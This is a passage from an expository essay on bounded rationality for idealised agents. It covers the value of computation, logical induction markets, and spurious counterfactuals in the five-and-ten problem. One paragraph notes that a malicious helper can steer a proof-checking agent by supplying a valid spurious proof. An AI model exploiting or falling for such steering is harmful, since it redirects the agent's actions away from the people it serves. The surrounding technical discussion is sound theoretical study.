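The actual number of simulations can be much larger. Suppose one option succeeds half of the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, but the agent doesn't know which. It simulates the uncertain option. Whenever the successes and failures are equal in number, the agent knows exactly as much as it did at the start, so if a simulation was worth running then, another is worth running now. Very occasionally, the agent will run so many simulations that together they outweigh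 anything it could have gained from the decision, even though each one was worth running at the time.

The value of examining an option also depends on what else is available. Hay and colleagues give an example in which a risky option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, a safer one is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third has a known value. If the known value is 0, examining the safer option is useless, because the agent would choose that option whatever the result. If the known value is 1, examining the safer option is worth 0.375 before costs, and examining the risky one is worth only 0.25. So an agent can't decide how much thought to give each option without considering the others.

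Finding the best policy takes a lot of computation, so programmers use shortcuts. The simplest is the myopic policy, which values each simulation as if it had to be the last, and so tends to stop too early. Suppose the agent knows that one option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the other has succeeded in two simulations out of four. In Hay and colleagues' standard model, the agent estimates the uncertain option's success rate at 50 per cent. Another success would raise the estimate to 57 per cent, which isn't enough to change the choice, so the next simulation seems worthless. But two successes in a row would raise it to 62.5 per cent, so a pair of simulations has some value. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the value of a single sample is often zero.

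Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. They tested it on artificial problems with 25 options, across a wide range of costs per simulation and with 1,000 trials. It clearly beat the myopic policy and a standard bandit rule, even when they paired the bandit rule with a good stopping rule.

They also modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to use estimates of value when choosing which next moves to simulate. With 10,000 simulations per move on a 9 × 9 board, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against a version with the usual bandit rule. To get this result, they had to set a cost per simulation, which they chose by trying several values and seeing which won most often.

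### What the price leaves out

All these models assume that draws give the agent unbiased information. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the agent reads off the option's exact utility. Hay and colleagues' simulations are noisy, but their average approaches the truth as the agent runs more of them. But an agent that reasons about its options can make mistakes, and a longer search gives it more opportunities to make them. Suppose it badly overrates 1 per cent of the options it examines, so that they look better than any others. By the formula for n draws, its chance of meeting at least one of these is about 10 per cent after ten draws and 95 per cent after 299. The agent keeps whichever option looks best, so in this case more draws make its decision worse.

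The agent also can't guarantee, however much it thinks, that its draws include the best option. Brockbank and colleagues remark that such a guarantee would seem to require an omniscient procedure, one with advance knowledge of the decision's outcome. They describe an experiment with a modified game of Battleship in which people could reliably pick the most informative questions from a list but rarely thought of them unaided.

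A correct cost would also have to include every effect that thinking has on the world. In the usual formal model, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out, a computation has a cost and changes the agent's beliefs but has no other effects. Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, point out that models like Ortega and colleagues' assume the environment stays the same while the agent deliberates. They calculate what the agent loses if the environment changes during that time.

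In their example, an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions when one becomes worse by 2 and the other better by 5. It notices one step too late and acts on its old probabilities, so its average gain is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5. If it can deliberate a lot (b = 5 in the formula above), adjusting in time would have gained it about 4.9, net of the cost of deliberating. It therefore loses about 3.4 by adjusting late. If the same change arrives in four equal steps, the agent has almost caught up after the first and loses only about 0.7 in total. A more capable deliberator still takes a loss when the change happens, because it is still using its old policy.

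If the agent can foresee such losses, it can count them against further thinking. The party guest could count the risk of missing her bus against looking up the timetables. But to estimate that risk, she would need to know when the bus leaves, which is one of the things she wants to look up.

### Deciding how to decide

The guest's difficulty is general. To count thinking as a cost, an agent has to estimate how much computation it will take and what it is likely to yield, and making that estimate takes computation too. The amount needed isn't always obvious. Gottwald and Braun compare two ways of finding an item in a list. Going through a million entries one by one takes half a million comparisons on average. If the list is in order, the agent can look at the middle entry, discard half of the list, and repeat, which takes about twenty. An agent that fails to notice the order will overestimate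 the computation needed by a factor of 25,000 and may decide not to search.

More accurate estimates tend to take more computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) improves on earlier measures by accounting for possible later computations and for actions beyond the immediate one. By the paper's own account, these improvements take so much extra computation that they have limited practical use for now.

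Ortega and colleagues argue that counting the cost of thinking leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent can't find the policy with the highest utility U because the search would take too long. It decides to maximise U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating a policy. But that is another maximisation problem, typically harder than the original, and solving it has a cost C′ that the agent has left out. If it tries to include C′, it faces a third problem with a cost of its own, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman's 1991 article on limited rationality is titled *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...*. The regress seems to support Savage's suspicion that putting the cost of thinking into his theory would lead to paradox.

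Ortega and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the agent to reason about its costs. Their agent tries only to maximise U, improving its policy until it unexpectedly runs out of resources and has to act on the policy it has reached. A person packing a suitcase until the taxi arrives is in this position. She seems to an observer to have weighed the benefits of careful packing against the time it takes, but she was only packing as well as she could when the doorbell rang. The observer describes her behaviour as a trade-off between utility and cost, but she never reasons about that trade-off, so no regress begins.

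This works as a description of limited agents, but it is little use to them as advice. The pi bettor wants to know whether to start calculating at all, and knowing that something will eventually interrupt her doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues deny only that thinking about how much to think can serve as a complete theory of limited rationality. They don't object to agents that do it.

Another answer is to stop the regress after one level. The agent uses a quick rule to decide how much to think, and doesn't check whether that rule was the best one. Hay and colleagues' Go program does this, using a cost per simulation that they set beforehand and kept the same for every move of every game. Nobody has shown that the program thinks for the optimal length of time, and Hay and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the true cost of a simulation accurately. The program still beat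 the version that didn't consider the value of its simulations. The regress therefore rules out an agent that provably thinks exactly as much as it should, but an agent can still gain by thinking about when to stop.

To work well, a rule that takes little computation must be tuned on many similar decisions. Hay and colleagues could find a good value for the cost of thinking because they could play thousands of games of Go under the same conditions. Someone who faces an unfamiliar decision once has no such record, and can only hope that it resembles decisions she has faced before.

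### Choosing a program instead

We can also assign a cost to a whole method of deciding. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes an approach in which the agent chooses between Turing machines and incurs a cost for the complexity of the one it picks, for instance its running time. The paper contrasts this with an older approach that has no such cost but allows only very simple machines. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed the cost-based approach for games in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) and for single decision-makers in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011).

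In the pi bet, such an agent might compare a program that immediately takes the 0.6 with one that calculates the digit and then chooses. The calculating program earns 0.8 on average before costs, but its running time costs far more than the extra 0.2. The charge covers everything a program does, including deciding how long to think, so there is no regress within the program. But somebody still has to choose the program, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge in *Algorithmic Rationality* that they assume the agents understand what each program costs, and that they don't charge them for working out which one is best.

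Charging for programs doesn't remove the need for probabilities either. If the digit is 1, a third program that gambles on it without calculating anything beats both others. The cautious program comes out ahead only because the agent thinks the digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. The 0.2 value of learning the digit depends on the same belief. An agent that gave the digit a 90 per cent chance of being 1 would gamble, and would conclude by the same formula that calculating the digit was worth at most 0.06. Halpern and Pass note that calculating such probabilities might also take a lot of computation, and the agent can't work out which probability to start from using the value of a computation.

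## How can an agent assign probabilities to facts it could in principle work out?

The pi bettor takes the sure 0.6 because she gives the digit an even chance of being 1. Under ordinary probability theory, she can't assign that probability, since the digit follows from what she already knows.

The digit isn't chosen at random, so it may not be obvious what an even chance means here. MacFie explains it in terms of bets. An agent's degree of belief in a mathematical claim corresponds to the price it would consider fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. For the bettor, that price is 50 cents. The hard part is saying which prices are reasonable for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

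### No room for doubt

Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. *Logical Induction* applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", because in standard logic a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A reasoner who obeys this law must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the reasoner must give the claim probability 0.

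This matters for choice because the gamble on the digit is then worth exactly 1 or exactly 0, and a bettor who hasn't calculated the digit can't tell which.

More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a program P assigned a probability to every statement about what computer programs do, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. Then a program Q could run P to find the probability of the statement "Q outputs 0", and output 1 if that probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. If Q outputs 0, running Q proves the statement, so P must assign it a probability of 1, but then Q would output 1. If Q outputs 1, the statement is refutable, so P must assign it a probability of 0, but then Q would output 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so P can't exist. The Simplified Adversarial Offer raises a similar problem, because there too the facts depend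 on what the agent concludes about them.

So a computer's probabilities can approach the ideal at best, and they will be wrong about something at every stage.

### Attempts before 2016

*Logical Induction* traces awareness of the problem back to I. J. Good, who in 1950 suggested a weaker version of the laws for reasoners with limited resources. Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage took a similar approach. Proposals like Hacking's require an agent to respect an implication only after proving it. The bettor may then give her digit an even chance, but she may also give it a 90 per cent chance, since she has proved nothing either way. This gap is filled by an idea in Savage's own paper, that an agent with no better information should give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true.

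In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what makes beliefs coherent for someone who has finished reasoning. Such a reasoner assigns every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as they see more and more instances of it hold.

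Kurt Gödel had expressed a similar thought in a passage that MacFie quotes. His example was the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of pi is not 0. He said the claim's probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask for which n the probability would pass 0.999.

No computable process can have beliefs that approach both coherence and certainty about every general claim whose instances all hold. *Logical Induction* gives up the requirement of certainty and calls the resulting reasoner a logical inductor. If Gödel's claim is true but has no proof, a logical inductor becomes almost sure of each further instance, but its confidence in the general claim levels off below 1.

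Logical induction also changes the traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability, which is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks them, as with the two 60-cent tickets. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every bookmaker. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test, and *Logical Induction* provides one by limiting how much the bookmaker can compute.

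### Shares in sentences

The reasoner in *Logical Induction* runs a market. Every day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, so a price of 75 cents is a probability of 75 per cent.

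Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a growing public list, like a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. In the paper's standard example, the list on day n contains every statement with a proof of at most n characters.

The customers, called traders, are computer programs that take all the prices so far as input and place orders. A trader must compute its orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, a trader limited to n³ steps has a thousand steps on day 10 and a million on day 100.

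Suppose the market keeps selling "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10. After that it gains another 50 cents every day, and it never risked losing more than $5. This trader exploits the market. To define exploitation in general, *Logical Induction* considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far, and values the trader's holdings under each. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Requiring a lower bound excludes gamblers who double their stake after every loss, because their possible losses have no limit.

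*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as, roughly, a market in which no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and tolerates only finite risk can earn unlimited profits.

Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a proof then appears that at least one of the two sentences is true, the trader's shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one. MacFie leaves out sentences that nobody can prove or refute, since bets on them never pay out. The market can still price them, because their prices have to fit with those of other sentences.

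This feature is useful for an agent that is smaller than its world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent, Emmy, can't use the standard Bayesian method of starting with complete hypotheses about the world and ruling some out. A trader needs only a fragment of a hypothesis. For example, if a sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader that buys both gains 10 cents, whatever the sentence is about. The market's prices gradually come to reflect many such fragments, without any trader having to understand the whole world.

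### How the algorithm finds prices

*Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, its algorithm takes the first n programs from a list of all efficient traders. It runs each with every whole-dollar budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget allows. It then merges these orders into those of one large trading firm. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of one half raised to the power k + b, so traders far down the list have very little influence.

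Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. Suppose the firm has only two traders, and they trade shares in only one sentence, whose price is p. The first buys 10 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second buys 20 × (0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so the firm makes no net trade. With many sentences, the algorithm tries tables of prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to less than $1 over all the days, so the firm can't exploit the market. No single trader can either, because a trader with unlimited gains and limited losses would give the firm unlimited gains too.

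Such prices always exist because every trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. It would buy below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell at 50 cents or above, when the sentence is false. If the trader's orders change continuously, then between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

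*Logical Induction* compares this to a woman whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, she will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If she becomes sure that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if she becomes sure that it is false, it becomes true. Her probability can be stable only if it stays so close to 80 per cent that she can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below. A logical inductor's prices for claims of this form approach 80 cents. It can therefore hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, although the program P from the earlier argument could not exist.

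### Digits of pi

If a logical inductor's prices never reflected a pattern, some trader could use the pattern to exploit it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and finding its n-th output takes 2ⁿ days. A trader can buy the sentence "the n-th output is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents, wait for the result, and repeat. To avoid unlimited losses, the market must eventually learn to price the n-th sentence near $1 by day n. If it has learned this by day 20, it will price the 20th sentence near $1 then, more than a million days before the source of proofs confirms it. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The market also learns to make the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to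 about $1, even when it can't tell which one is true.

How well the market can price digits of pi depends on which digits they are. A computer can calculate the first n digits in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n, so an efficient trader can work out the n-th digit by day n. A logical inductor therefore eventually prices sentences about the n-th digit close to $1 or $0 on day n. For digits that the market can't calculate in time, *Logical Induction* uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has too many digits to write out in the observable universe.

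Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. *Logical Induction* calls the digits at these positions pseudorandom and proves that the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Shares would pay 10 cents on average, so a trader could profit by buying each time if the price kept falling to 8 cents, or by selling if it kept rising to 12.

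The market can reach this price without any theorem about how often 7s occur, and nobody has even proved that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's digits in the long run. The price can also reflect partial results. MacFie notes that someone who knows only that a remote digit is odd should regard 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as equally likely, which raises the chance of a 7 from 10 to 20 per cent.

In a long series of bets like the original one, each on a binary digit at one of these remote positions, the price of "this digit is 1" approaches 50 cents. An agent that uses these prices as its probabilities values each gamble at about 0.5 and takes the sure 0.6, as most people would.

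### No date on the guarantee

These results describe what happens as the number of days grows without end, so they guarantee nothing about any particular day. *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor remains one even if every price on the 23rd day is set to zero, because no trader can make unlimited money from any finite number of bad days. An agent that runs for a finite time could therefore bet at absurd prices throughout and still satisfy the criterion, as long as its prices would have become sensible had it kept running.

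No program can calculate in general how long the prices take to become reliable. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. Anyone could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price is ever too low after a named day. If the sentence is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it is unprovable, its price would settle below $1, so for some level it would eventually be too low after the named day. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof, so no program can calculate these days.

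The particular algorithm does somewhat better than the criterion requires, because its construction limits how much each trader can gain. The firm never gains as much as $1, and the other traders in it can lose at most $2 in total, so any one trader's gain, multiplied by its weight in the firm, stays below $3. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has a weight of 1/2,048, so it can never gain more than $6,144. If it makes 10 cents each time the market underprices some type of theorem, it can do this at most about 61,000 times. If the same trader were thirtieth on the list, the limit would be about 64 billion times. The list can be in any order, so the price of a digit on an early day depends on which traders were put first. The theory still doesn't determine what probability the pi bettor should start from for a single bet.

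The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it tests whole tables of prices one after another. *Logical Induction* presents it as a theoretical model, comparable to AIXI's weighting of all computable environments, and says it isn't meant for practical use. The algorithm sets prices every day whether or not any decision depends on them, so an agent would still need some other way to decide whether a calculation was worth starting.

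Logical induction establishes that a computable reasoner can be uncertain about logical facts in an orderly way, and that giving even odds on unpredictable digits is a sound long-run policy. But it doesn't give an agent with one decision to make and an hour to think a reason to trust the probability it has reached when the hour ends.

### When a calculation can pass for a coin toss

Assigning even odds to a digit of pi treats it like a coin toss, and many models of limited reasoning likewise treat an unfinished calculation as if it were random. The 0.2 value of learning the digit is an average over two results, only one of which was ever possible. Critics object that this misdescribes the problem. MacFie agrees that whether a proof exists is not random, and quotes Gottlob Frege's remark that mathematics is poor ground for induction because it lacks the uniformity found in other fields. The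 numbers 9 and 11, for example, each have their own properties, so they aren't like two draws from an urn.

An agent limited to efficient betting rules seems to lose nothing by treating the remote digits of pi as if they were coin tosses. If the digits are pseudorandom, any efficient rule for choosing which of them to bet on will win as often, in the long run, as it would against a fair coin. The agent would lose something by treating "17 × 23 = 391" the same way, because it could easily work out the answer.

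Treating a computable fact as random can also fail when someone else has already computed it. Suppose a bookmaker has computed a thousand remote binary digits and sells tickets at 45 cents that pay $1 if a given digit is 1. Someone who gives each digit even odds values a ticket at 50 cents and so has reason to buy. But if the bookmaker offers tickets only on digits that are 0, every ticket loses. Even odds were right for the thousand digits as a group, but not for the ones the bookmaker chose to sell. MacFie avoids the problem by assuming that the agent bets "against nature", on questions that come up in practice and that no opponent has selected.

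The answers to different calculations can also be linked, unlike separate coin tosses. *Logical Induction* describes a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence. But if someone makes an even-money bet of $1 on each of the thousand sentences in a group and treats them as separate tosses, she will expect to finish within about $60 of where she started, when she will actually win or lose $1,000. Her forecasting record will also look terrible, because she gave 50 per cent to a thousand claims that all came out the same way. A logical inductor can avoid this mistake because it also prices combinations. It learns to price "both of these sentences are true" at 50 cents if they belong to the same group, whereas the price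 for two separate tosses would be 25 cents.

Treating an unfinished calculation as a chance event causes the most trouble when the calculation is the agent's own decision. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the first option pays ½ for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent treats its own choice as a coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing on the first option. The second option then looks worth 0.6, so the agent takes it and gets nothing. If the agent had put the chance at 40 per cent, the second option would have looked worth only 0.4, and it would have taken the first. The agent's estimate therefore changes the result, whereas beliefs about a real coin don't affect how it lands. More experience doesn't help, because the more reliably the agent takes the first option, the closer the second option's apparent value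 gets to 1.

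## What goes wrong when an agent considers an option it will not take?

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent's payoff depends on its belief about its own choice. Such beliefs can also cause problems when they don't affect the payoffs. The party guest who is certain that she always leaves by ten has no good way to work out what staying until two would be worth, even if her certainty doesn't affect the party. The any-option assumption, that an agent can coherently consider every option, may fail whenever an agent knows enough about itself to rule one out.

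### Dividing by zero

The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

Suppose the guest thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will stay until two, and a 15 per cent chance that she will stay until two and enjoy it. The probability that she will enjoy it if she stays is then 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent. If she is certain that she won't stay, both chances are zero, and the same division gives 0/0, which is undefined. The expected utility of staying depends on probabilities like this one, so it is undefined too.

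In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that in a deterministic world, an accurate enough description of an agent gives probability zero to every action except the one it will take. Demski and Garrabrant add that a logically omniscient agent has this problem if it knows its own program, because it already knows the program's output. An agent with less computing power may still work out its output, and then it has the same problem.

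The problem affects evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an action by conditioning on the agent's taking it. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) considers it an important argument for causal decision theory (CDT) that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible. In the standard formal version of CDT, the agent uses a graph of causes and effects in which its own action is a node. To evaluate an action, it removes the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to the action, and follows the arrows leading out, without ever dividing by the action's probability.

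But someone has to draw the graph. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of an agent would be in terms of transistors or neurons, and that it isn't obvious how to turn that into a graph in which "the action" is a single node.

Considering such an option also raises a logical problem, because if an agent's code makes it output 5, a world in which the same code outputs 10 is contradictory, like a world in which 17 × 23 isn't 391. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call claims about such worlds "counterpossibles". Some seem sensible. For example, computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), and the description would seem just as good after someone had proved that P and NP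 are different. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so after that proof "encryption would become unbreakable" would follow from P = NP equally well.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent could avoid probabilities altogether and rely on proofs about what its actions lead to. Demski and Garrabrant test this idea on the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In plain words, the two programs involved are:

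```
AGENT
  Search for a long time for a proof of some sentence of this form:
    "If AGENT takes 5, the payoff is x,
     and if AGENT takes 10, the payoff is y."
  If the search finds one where x is greater than y, take 5.
  Otherwise, take 10.
```

UNIVERSE
  If AGENT takes 10, pay 10.
  If AGENT takes 5, pay 5.
```

The agent has the code of both programs. Demski and Garrabrant show that if it searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5 bill, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 pays more, and so to take the $10.

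The result depends on what "if" means in standard logic. "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is a million".

### Löb's theorem

The result also depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

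An article in the journal Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, everything they prove is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P. Yet the axioms can prove this statement for a given P only if they can also prove P itself. Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is.

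The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. L and "L is provable" together give P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. If P is provable, P is true, by the supposition. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. This is exactly what L states, and the system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it has proved L.
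4. The system can now also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P.

### A proof that the ten is worth nothing

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find a proof.
2. P gives 5 for the smaller bill and 0 for the larger one, so the agent takes the $5.
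3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating the second half of P as a description of what would happen if it took the $10, when that half is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". More generally, a spurious counterfactual makes an option look bad only because the agent won't take it.

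Drawing options at random doesn't help. An agent that drew "take the $10" a thousand times and evaluated it by this method would calculate a payoff of $0 every time.

More thought doesn't help either. The agent takes the $10 by default if it searches only briefly and finds nothing, but a longer search turns up the spurious proof. Thinking further can't expose an error in P, because P is true, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what that option pays.

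People don't seem to have this problem. As Demski and Garrabrant note, someone who knows she will take the $10 may also have an absurd idea of what would happen if she took the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. Her idea does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent has an equally absurd idea about the better one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. Critch uses it to show that agents that can write proofs about themselves and each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that avoided all such reasoning would give up this benefit.

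An agent with little time might let someone else search for proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof it is given and takes whichever action the proof proves to be best. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its program always chose a given policy.) A malicious helper can supply a spurious proof, and the agent will accept it because it is valid.

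### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" in designing their agent, which takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would take the $10, since "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10" follows in a few steps from the universe's code. But if the universe's code is long and complicated, a proof that works through it is long too. A spurious proof can skip most of the code, so it may be the shortest.

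*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) calculates how an agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches through possible payoffs. The agent in this model has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

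Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill checks a payoff of 5 first for the $5 and a payoff of 0 first for the $10. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove anything about what happens if it does, so it would record a payoff of 0 for the $10. It would record 5 for the $5 and take the $5. So if "the agent doesn't take the $10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

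Suppose the agent checks a payoff of 10 first for each bill, and takes the larger bill if the recorded payoffs are equal. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record 10 for that bill and take it, so no such proof can exist if the axioms are sound. The agent records the true payoffs and takes the $10.

With two options and no ties, the agent goes wrong when the first payoff it checks for the better option is lower than both the worse option's true payoff and the first payoff it checks for the worse option. Benson-Tilsen proves that only a search that starts with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees the best result without knowing the payoffs in advance.

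The agent makes this error only if it also knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Otherwise it can't conclude that it would find the spurious proof before the genuine one. Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of self-knowledge dangerous.

A search order that is safe when an agent chooses its own action can fail when the agent evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Their method looks first for a proof that some action pays 3, then for a proof that one pays 2, then 1. It can prove that the program never outputs Med, and therefore that "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If it checks Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best option.

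### A small chance of doing something else

A common reply is that no real agent is completely certain of its actions, because its hardware might fail even if it knows its code perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent which is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent. They also argue that if an action has a small probability, its conditional expected utility is defined but not necessarily reasonable.

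In one example, an agent is confident it will take the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would have many other problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage reduces the agent's utility by 100. Since going right would mean the agent was damaged, the expected utility of going right is 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore goes left, which makes it true that only a cosmic ray would send it right.

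If the same agent normally went right, damage would explain almost none of the times it did, and going right would be worth about 10. Going left would then suggest damage. The conditional probabilities therefore favour whichever path the agent already takes, even though the paths are the same in both cases.

Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent would pay a significant sum to be reset if it learned that it had taken the best action. They conclude that the 0/0 is only part of the problem. A probability conditional on an action reflects whatever might cause the agent to take it, and those causes may be irrelevant to what the action would achieve. A different repair, in which the agent deliberately takes each option now and then, at least gives it real evidence about each one.

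### Playing chicken with the universe

*Controlling Constant Programs* argues that an agent that is a fixed program, and so can only ever give one output, can still consider others because it doesn't yet know which one it will give. It can prove what would follow from each action, and its conclusions about every action look consistent as long as it can't prove that it won't take a particular one. To consider its options, the agent therefore must not know its choice until it makes it.

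Vladimir Nesov proposed a way to guarantee this ignorance, in which the agent should "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev, turns the idea into a program:

1. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff for each action such that it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
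3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, also known as playing chicken with the universe, under which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the universe's code "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10". Suppose it could also prove "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0". Together these statements imply that it doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false. If its axioms are sound, the spurious proof therefore doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10 without having to apply the chicken rule.

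This ensures that the agent chooses correctly whenever it can prove the true payoff of every action. Starting the search with the highest possible payoff, as Benson-Tilsen recommends, has much the same effect.

However, the rule needs a halting oracle, because the agent has to know that no proof exists, and a real program can only search up to some limit. Slepnev criticises an earlier version for relying on such a limit, because nothing in the problem determines what it should be. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. The obvious translation is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one existing framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

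When an agent that follows the chicken rule considers an action it won't take, it can always explain the action by supposing that it had proved it wouldn't take it. But if it proved that and took the action anyway, its axioms would have to be unsound. The agent may therefore imagine a world in which its own logic has failed, much as the agent on the left path imagines that a cosmic ray has hit it.

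### Troll Bridge

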